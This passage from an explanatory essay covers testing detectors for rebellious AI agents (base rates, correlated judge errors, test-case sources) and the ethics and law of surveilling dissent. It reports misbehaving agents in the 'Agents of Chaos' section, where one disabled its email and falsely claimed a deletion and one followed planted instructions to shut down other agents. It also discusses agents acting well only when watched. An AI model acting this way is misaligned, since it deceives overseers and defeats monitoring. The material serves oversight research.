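Suppose a company runs 2,000 agents, 20 of which are rebelling. Its detector catches 90% of rebels and wrongly flags 5% of other agents. It will flag 18 of the 20 rebels, but also 99 of the other 1,980 agents. Only 18 of its 117 flags, or about 15%, are right.

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the base rate. If only two of the 2,000 agents were rebelling, fewer than 2% of the flags would be correct. In a laboratory test where half the agents were rebels, 95% would be correct. A buyer should ask for the two error rates separately and calculate the share for its own agents, even if it has to guess how many of them rebel.

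The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) works through a similar case for US security agencies, with 10 spies among 10,000 employees. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail 1,598 loyal employees. With a higher threshold for failing, the test would fail only 39 loyal employees but catch only two spies. Both results assume a test more accurate than the polygraph appears to be. The Council advised agencies that use polygraph screening to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further.

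### Adding a second check

The company could run a second check on the 117 flagged agents. If this check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, it would confirm about 16 of the 18 rebels and about five of the 99 others. About 77% of the remaining flags would be right, but the company would miss four rebels instead of two.

However, two checks often make the same mistakes, as the copies of Claude Opus 5.5 did in the Hanabi tests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared mistakes among language models that judged which of two answers was better. They built ten judges from five small open-weight models, each with two different prompts. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always make mistakes together. With $n$ judges and an average correlation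 of $\bar{\rho}$, the equivalent number of independent judges is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

which comes to about 3.5 for the ten judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

The correlations between these judges show how much of its value a second check could lose, although the judges weren't looking for rebels. The table applies these correlations to the 2,000 agents.

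| Correlation between the two checks' errors | Rebels flagged by both | Others flagged by both | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 5 | 77% |
| 0.21 | 17 | 25 | 40% |
| 0.56 | 17 | 58 | 23% |

Running the second check on another company's model may not help. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different developers shared errors about as much as models from the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find that models shared more errors when they had the same developer or base architecture, but also when they were individually accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise reports that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase.

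Mixing strong and weak models worked better. When Hossain and colleagues added five open-weight judges to six leading ones, the equivalent number of independent judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. A second check that uses a different kind of evidence would probably help even more. If the first check reads a worker's messages, the second could recount one of that worker's shelves.

### What to measure

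Overall accuracy is a poor measure when rebels are rare. The detector in the example classifies 95% of the 2,000 agents correctly, but a program that never flagged any agent would classify 99% correctly.

As with the protest forecasts, precision (here the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of rebels flagged) are more useful. Estimating either one reliably takes enough test cases. If a detector catches 18 of 20 rebels in a test, its true recall could plausibly be from 70% to 97%. If it raises no false alarms among 100 honest agents, its true false alarm rate could still be about 3%, which would mean around 60 false alarms in the company.

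If the detector gives probabilities, they should also be calibrated to the company's own base rate. A detector calibrated on a test set that is half rebels will be badly overconfident at the company, where rebels are much rarer. It could report a 95% probability for a flag that has only a 15% chance of being right.

A false alarm rate also needs a unit. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes a hypothetical small computer network that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of which come from break-ins. If a detector caught all 20 and wrongly flagged one harmless record in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected the security officer to stop paying attention to them. If each of the company's 2,000 agents sends 50 messages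 a day, a detector that wrongly flags one message in 1,000 will raise about 100 false alarms daily. A tester should therefore report false alarms per agent per day (here 0.05), so that the company can work out how many investigators it needs.

Time to detection runs from the first act of resistance to the alarm. The average can mislead because it usually leaves out rebels the detector never finds. A detector that catches half of them within an hour and misses the rest would still average under an hour. It is better to report the share of all rebels caught within an hour, a day and a week. Reid and colleagues also suggest measuring "time to discovery", which in their example is how long a manager takes to trace a faulty production plan back to one misread number.

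Finally, the detector should identify the cause of each rebellion. Suppose 12 of the 18 rebels it catches are objecting and six are undermining the work. A detector that labels all 18 as saboteurs has the same precision and recall in detecting rebellion as one that tells the two groups apart, but it would lead the company to suspend 12 agents it should have listened to.

### Where test cases come from

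| Source | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted rebels | Whether the detector catches known kinds of resistance, and how quickly | The detector may learn to recognise the script |
| Agents trained to resist | Whether it catches resistance that varies from run to run | The training may have produced a reflex, with no plan behind it |
| Games with known roles | Whether it can find opponents that lie and adapt | Players are following instructions to deceive, and traitors are common |
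| Live deployments | What refusals, faults and attacks look like in practice | Nobody has a reliable list of the rebels |

Agents scripted to rebel are the best source of data for measuring time to detection, because the tester knows exactly when the resistance began. Games make it easy to check suspicions against the truth, but 40% of the players in five-player Avalon are evil, so a detector's precision there is a poor estimate of its precision in a workplace where 1% of agents are rebels.

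The first three sources share a problem, which *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) examines in detail. A tester has to label each case as deceptive or honest, and the label depends on what the model believes and intends. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be reacting to the name without trying to make Alice believe anything. To find out, the tester would have to change the situation, for example by making Alice visibly sceptical, and see whether the model changed its approach.

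Role-play makes labelling even harder. In one test scenario, a model plays a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but surrounded it with descriptions of its posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. This was dishonest by the test's rules, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model meant to deceive anybody.

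In another scenario, a user asked a question about viruses, said that a correct answer would help them make a biological weapon, and demanded a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so deliberately. The obvious labelling rule counts this answer as a lie, but it is much closer to an open refusal. A detector trained on such labels could learn to classify open refusals as lies.

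Smith and colleagues also question the insider-trading scenario that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used to test their probes. The simulated trader has a detailed persona, so the model may interpret its instructions as a request to play a dishonest character. The probes' high scores may therefore be weaker evidence than they seem that the probes detect real deception.

### Six agents in a live deployment

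Live deployments can supply test cases that people writing scripted scenarios would be unlikely to think of. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six language-model agents their own email accounts, file storage, a chat server and control of a computer. Twenty researchers tried for two weeks to make the agents misbehave. Several episodes would be hard for a rebellion detector to interpret correctly.

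| What the agent did | What it could look like | What was behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Ash disabled its own email program and claimed to have deleted a message that was still there | Sabotage and a cover-up | Someone other than its owner wanted a secret deleted, and Ash had no tool for deleting one email |
| Quinn kept stopping in the middle of answers about politically sensitive topics | Refusal | The company that hosted its model was cutting off the answers |
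| Ash tried to get other agents to shut down and removed people from the server | Hostility | A researcher had planted instructions in a document that Ash treated as its rules |
| Jarvis refused to change a bank account number in stored emails | Disobedience | The request came from someone other than its owner and would have meant tampering with records |
| Doug refused to move a file and warned another agent, Mira, about the person who had asked | The start of a collective revolt | The request resembled an attempt to probe their computers |

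Jarvis and Doug had good reason to refuse. Quinn had not refused, and its written reasoning shows it was preparing an answer. Ash's attempts to shut down other agents did harm, but the remedy was to remove the planted document.

A test set with only saboteurs and untroubled compliant agents can't show whether a detector confuses these cases. It can also make the false alarm rate look too low. Suppose 100 of the company's 1,980 other agents have a fault such as a sticking scanner, and the detector flags half of them but only 2.6% of the rest. That gives the same 99 false alarms as before. A test without faulty agents would give a false alarm rate of 2.6% instead of 5%. On a day when 400 agents had faults, there would be about 240 false alarms.

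The deployment also produced a second check that added almost nothing. A researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner, Andy, and saying that an impostor had taken over Andy's accounts. Both agents correctly disbelieved the email, but they confirmed their judgment by asking Andy's chat account, which the email said was stolen, and then treated each other's agreement as extra evidence. Both would probably have made the same mistake if the email had been true.

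Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen. They did not estimate how often they do, or record every failed attempt. Several researchers tried to impersonate Ash's owner before one found a way that worked, so a few failed attempts to fool a detector are weak evidence that it can't be fooled.

### When the test differs from the job

Both laboratory and field tests can make a detector look better than it is, and the National Research Council concluded that polygraph studies had this problem. Laboratory tests varied less than real examinations, and participants in mock crimes had little to lose. The council found no convincing theory or evidence for some examiners' claim that the polygraph would work better when more was at stake. Field studies often had no independent way to establish who was lying, and sometimes the polygraph result influenced the outcome of the case.

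A company could make the same mistake by investigating only the agents that its detector flags. It would never find the rebels that the detector missed, so recall would appear perfect. Checking a random sample of unflagged agents helps, but finding missed rebels this way is slow. If there were two among 1,883 unflagged agents, a check of 100 would find at least one only about 10% of the time.

Developers can also fit a detector too closely to its test cases. Axelsson raised this objection to an earlier evaluation of break-in detectors, whose developers had practised on data very similar to the test data. A fairer test would use kinds of rebellion that the developers hadn't seen. If they had seen late counts and false excuses, for example, the tester could use wrong numbers and true but misleading excuses.

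Agents may also recognise a test. Smith and colleagues asked Google's Gemini models whether they were likely to meet certain test prompts in real use, and the models rated most of them much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed the job of the person who had written each test prompt, AI safety researcher was one of its most common answers. The questions themselves may have made the models more suspicious. But if an agent behaves well whenever it suspects a test, a detector developed only on its behaviour in tests has no examples of what it does at other times. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can yet check whether detectors trained on simple, staged deception also work on strategic deception, because researchers lack examples of it that they can label with confidence.

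### Testing in stages

Reid and colleagues recommend increasing a system's exposure to the real world gradually, and investigating any disagreement between stages before moving on. For a rebellion detector, their four stages could look like this:

1. In simulations, scripted and trained rebels work among honest agents, some of which have faults. Testers repeat each run many times, because the same agents can behave differently from one run to the next.
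2. In an isolated copy of the workplace, the agents use the same models, prompts and tools as they will in deployment. Even a small change to a prompt can amount to testing a different agent.
3. In a small pilot, the detector watches real work, and people review its flags before anyone acts on them. The extra supervision can hide problems that will appear once it ends.
4. In full deployment, people keep monitoring the detector for known failures and looking for new ones.

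They suggest multiplying the failure rate in simulation by a safety factor to allow for the gap between simulation and reality. With a factor of 2, a false alarm rate of 5% becomes 10%, and the company should plan for 198 false alarms instead of 99. Choosing the factor takes judgement, and it should be larger when the real setting is more complex.

If a language model reads the agents' messages to decide which of them rebelled, testers should compare its judgements with people's, and repeat this whenever the system changes. Reid and colleagues also recommend a red team, a group that tries to make the system fail. The team should be independent of the developers, who have deadlines to meet.

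That report mainly covers unreliable agents, not deceptive ones, and an agent that behaves well only when it is watched could pass every stage. Testers could look for such agents by telling only some agents about the detector and comparing the two groups. The red team should also know how the detector works, since a real rebel might find out.

### What a test report should contain

Before accepting a detector, a buyer should expect the test report to include:

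- who ran the test, and whether they stood to gain from a good result
- how many rebels of each kind, justified refusals and innocent faults the test included, and how the testers knew which was which
- the numbers of correct flags, misses and false alarms, with ranges of uncertainty and the expected precision at several base rates
- false alarms per agent per day
- the share of all rebels caught within an hour, a day and a week
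- a table comparing the true causes with the causes the detector gave
- results for kinds of rebellion that the developers had not seen, and for agents that knew about the detector
- how often the checks were wrong about the same agent, if there was more than one check
- the models, prompts and tools that the testers used, and which changes would require a new test

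## The ethics and law of watching for dissent

Aha and Coman also left open the ethics of detecting rebellion. These depend largely on what the observer does with the evidence, which it can use to fix a grievance or to get rid of the people who have one.

Documents leaked in 2020 describe a "heat map" that ranked the stores of Whole Foods, Amazon's supermarket chain, by their risk of unionising. *Who's Got the Power* (Frerick, Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji, 2026), a paper by two US advocacy groups, reports that the map combined more than two dozen measures, including staff turnover, racial diversity, calls to human resources and recorded safety violations. A manager could use this map to find the stores where conditions most needed improving, or to decide where to start an anti-union campaign.

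### The case for detection

The main argument for detection is that it can prevent harm. Aha and Coman hold that every member of a team, human or artificial, should help maintain safety, ethical behaviour and solidarity, and should resist anything that undermines them. Team members can't resist sabotage they haven't noticed. When one AI agent corrupted the data of a shared study, for example, its teammates could protect the results only because an auditor found the problem in its code.

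Detection can also help people who are afraid to complain. Aha and Coman suggest that an agent could model its human teammates' emotions and use that model to decide whether to refuse a task on their behalf. An exhausted junior employee might never object, but would benefit if someone else noticed the exhaustion and objected.

Agents can still suspect each other without a detector. In the AI Village, the agents voted out GPT-5 over a baseless accusation. A tested method with known error rates could protect the innocent better than rumour.

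### The case against

Opponents of detection point out that protest is often legitimate and is easiest to stop at the start. In Granovetter's crowd of 100, removing the one person who was willing to act first would have prevented everyone else from joining. An employer that identifies early organisers may not need to punish them. *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* (Reiber, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes employers that used scheduling software to move pro-union workers to other stores, which diluted support for the union.

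Surveillance can also silence people whom nobody is watching. Frerick and colleagues argue that monitoring discourages the ordinary conversations that build trust among workers. The observer can also miss problems, since a worker who is afraid to discuss pay may be afraid to report a faulty machine.

Punishing people for predicted acts is even harder to justify. A worker who might be able to disprove a charge that she slowed down the line last Tuesday can't prove that she wouldn't have joined a strike next May. Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord (2024), in *The Technology of Outrage*, note that people can examine their learned responses and rebel against their own history. Their subject is bias in AI, but the point also applies here, because punishing someone for a predicted act denies them the chance to decide against it.

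Companies already sell such predictions. Frerick and colleagues describe a consultancy that in 2021 compiled details of hospital employees' finances, health, families and personalities, and scored how likely each was to support a union. Another company developed a product that searched social media to predict whether a job applicant would become a whistleblower. An employer could use it to reject applicants because they might one day report wrongdoing. The AI Now Institute's *Algorithmic Management* calls for outright bans on the most invasive forms of workplace surveillance, partly because such surveillance inhibits organising.

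The argument for detection is most convincing when the harm would be serious and the observer has no interest in silencing complaints. But governments and employers, the observers with the most power over the people they watch, often do have such an interest.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether facial recognition helps local governments in China control unrest. They collected 9,267 episodes of unrest reported in the news between 2014 and 2020. They also searched nearly three million government contracts for purchases by the police and other security agencies from facial-recognition companies.

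When unrest in a prefecture, a unit of local government, rose by one standard deviation, these agencies' purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so the agencies seem to have been reacting to it.

It is harder to tell whether the technology then reduced unrest, because agencies buy more of it where trouble is likely. Beraja and colleagues therefore identified local weather conditions that made unrest more likely when it was also occurring elsewhere in China, and checked whether those conditions had less effect in prefectures that had already bought more facial recognition.

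An extra standard deviation of past facial recognition purchases reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter. Weather that would add eight incidents in a prefecture with average purchases would add about six in one with purchases one standard deviation higher. The reduction was more than half when agencies had also bought surveillance cameras. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run local governments.

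Two of the four estimates of the effect of facial recognition alone are not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Unlike the weather, the purchases were deliberate, so prefectures that bought more may have differed in other ways. A fall in reported incidents also doesn't show that people had fewer grievances.

Only about a quarter of the events the study counted as unrest were protests. Another 30% were demands, such as for material aid or a change of policy, and 45% were threats, such as threats to boycott. Beraja and colleagues found a similar pattern for all three. This matters ethically because it suggests that the technology suppressed requests for help as well as disorder.

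The surveillance may also have funded its own improvement. Companies that won security contracts after periods of unrest had produced about 49% more software two years later, including software for commercial customers.

### Employers that look for organisers

Bronfenbrenner's *Testimony before the United States House Committee on Education and Labor* (2022) presented a survey of the lead union organisers in 286 workplace elections held in the United States between 2016 and mid-2021. Frerick and colleagues report that the survey found employer surveillance in 32% of the elections, compared with 14% around the turn of the century. The figures are rough because fewer than half of the organisers she contacted replied, and those who did could report only the surveillance they knew about or suspected.

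Reiber and colleagues reviewed 142 documents about union campaigns at Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University, and found cases of employers entering private group chats to look for organisers and for workers with grievances. Wiggin's *Weaponizing the Workplace*, a study of the union campaign at an Amazon warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama, found that the company monitored more than 43 Facebook groups, according to The American Prospect (2025). Workers had used such groups to discuss their grievances and ways around the company's digital surveillance.

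Reiber and colleagues deliberately left out employers' statements, and the lead author had helped organise the campaign at Boston University. Their study shows the methods employers have used, but not how common these are or how often they defeat a union.

### What the law allows

In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector workers who act together to improve their pay or conditions. The protection applies even without a union, and it begins when workers discuss these subjects with each other. The Act doesn't cover farm workers, domestic workers, independent contractors or supervisors.

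The Act doesn't mention surveillance, so the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces it, has developed its own rules. Surveillance is illegal if it is out of the ordinary and would tend to discourage protected activity. Employers have broken this rule by watching workers through binoculars and by photographing them in response to union activity. An employer can break it merely by giving workers the impression that it is watching them organise.

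However, an employer may keep using cameras and software it installed before organising began, as long as it doesn't direct them at organisers. This gives employers a reason to install them early. LPE Project's *Your Boss Is Probably Spying on You* reports that 68% of US workers experience at least one form of electronic monitoring. Mignucci (2025) argues in *Extraordinary Times, Extraordinary Measures* that the Board is wrong to treat such monitoring as ordinary, because it discourages organising at least as much as a manager who searches emails for signs of a union campaign.

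In October 2022, the Board's general counsel proposed a stricter rule. If monitoring interfered with protected activity, the Board would presume it illegal unless the employer showed a legitimate need that it couldn't meet in a less intrusive way. The general counsel's office withdrew the proposal in February 2025, after President Trump took office.

Retaliation is also hard to prove, because workers have to show that the employer knew about their protected activity and acted partly out of hostility to it. The employer can still win by showing that it would have taken the same action anyway, and software that records every missed quota makes it easy to find a reason for it. Federal law doesn't require employers to tell workers about the surveillance. Frerick and colleagues count 24 states with broad privacy laws, but only California's covers workers, and they can't sue under it.

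Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break this ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets the ban as covering only inferences from *biometric data*, such as a person's face, voice or way of typing. The ban would stop a warehouse system from inferring anger from a worker's voice, but not from the wording of her messages. Data protection law may prohibit the latter, since it restricts the use of information that reveals political opinions or trade union membership. The Commission also interprets the safety exception narrowly, so an employer can't use it to justify monitoring everyone's stress.

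The Act also bans AI systems that predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban would give protesters little protection where protest is legal, because predicting that someone will join a lawful strike isn't predicting a crime.

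### When the observed agent is artificial

These laws protect people, not AI agents, so they don't prohibit an observer from reading an agent's reasoning or examining its activations. Whether the observer should heed an agent's refusal is a separate question.

An agent that detects dissent in another agent has a practical reason to listen, because the dissent may point to a real problem, just as a smoke alarm may point to a fire. Some people would say that it needn't listen, since robots have no rights. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued that robots are tools for which their owners are responsible, and that people shouldn't build robots to which they owe anything. The practical reason applies even if she is right.

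Bridewell and colleagues defend something close to this practical view. They argue that the AI systems built so far are not moral agents, because they can't tell right from wrong or answer for what they do. They still want AI systems to be able to refuse a harmful order and give a reason. In their proposed design, one part of the system ranks the possible actions and another checks them against explicit norms. A person who reads the refusal could then see which norm led to it and decide whether that norm applied.

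Others think a refusal may matter for the system's own sake. This could be true even if the system isn't a moral agent, just as what happens to a baby matters even though the baby can't tell right from wrong. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or have interests of their own. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let some of its Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, partly as a precaution in case the models' welfare matters, which the company said was highly uncertain.

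For most decisions, the coordinator doesn't have to settle this disagreement. If a worker robot says aisle 7 is unsafe, checking the aisle is worthwhile on any of these views except one that ignores the content of refusals. The disagreement matters more when the objection turns out to be wrong. The coordinator then has no further reason to accommodate the robot if only the objection's content counts, but it may have a reason to give the robot different work if the robot has interests.

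Monitoring an AI agent can also mean monitoring the people who use it. In *Trilemma*, an observer that found out why the agents avoided Bob would have exposed private reports of harassment from the agents' users. If workers used agents to discuss their pay with each other, an employer monitoring the agents would in effect be monitoring the workers.

### Safeguards

| Safeguard | What it protects against | How it can fail |
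|---|---|---|
| Look for acts, not attitudes | Punishment for opinions or predictions | Organising is also an act |
| Record the stated reason | Treating an objection as a fault or an attack | The records become a list of dissenters |
| Have a person review each case before any sanction | Automatic punishment after a false alarm | The reviewer approves whatever the program recommends |
| Give the accused a right of reply | Mistakes that only the accused can explain | A saboteur learns what gave it away |
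| Separate the detector from whoever punishes | A search for evidence against a chosen target | Both answer to the same employer |

Limiting detection to acts rules out personality scores and whistleblower predictions, but it doesn't protect workers who talk about a union during a break. Detection has to be limited further, to acts that do harm or break a legitimate rule. Even then, an employer can enforce a rule selectively. Suppose 60 of 100 workers break a minor scanning rule in a month, including six of the ten union organisers. If the manager disciplines five of the six organisers and five of the other 54 rule-breakers, every punishment is for a real offence, yet the organisers who broke the rule are nine times as likely to be punished as the other workers who did. Nobody could see this pattern without a record of everyone the system flagged, including those who went unpunished.

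Human review helps only if the reviewer has the evidence and the authority to reject a flag. Without that authority, a reviewer does little more than sign off on the flag. Bridewell and colleagues describe a loan officer in this position, who tells a rejected applicant that there is nothing he can do because the program has decided.

US law already gives workers a limited right of reply. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, an employer that buys a background report on a worker must give the worker a copy before using it to dismiss or demote them, and the worker can dispute errors. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that this also applied to algorithmic scores bought from outside companies, but it has since rescinded that guidance. The Act doesn't cover an employer's own monitoring data. A coordinator could give an AI agent a similar right with little extra work,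 by showing it the evidence and reading its answer before suspending it.

Separating whoever detects dissent from whoever punishes it is the safeguard most likely to exist in name only. The consultancy that scored hospital workers was a separate company, but the employer was its client. Independence would require someone who also answers to the people being watched. Union contracts can provide this by setting limits on monitoring that both sides have agreed to. However, Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) reports a substantial mismatch between the workplaces where these tools may be most common and those where unions are negotiating over them.
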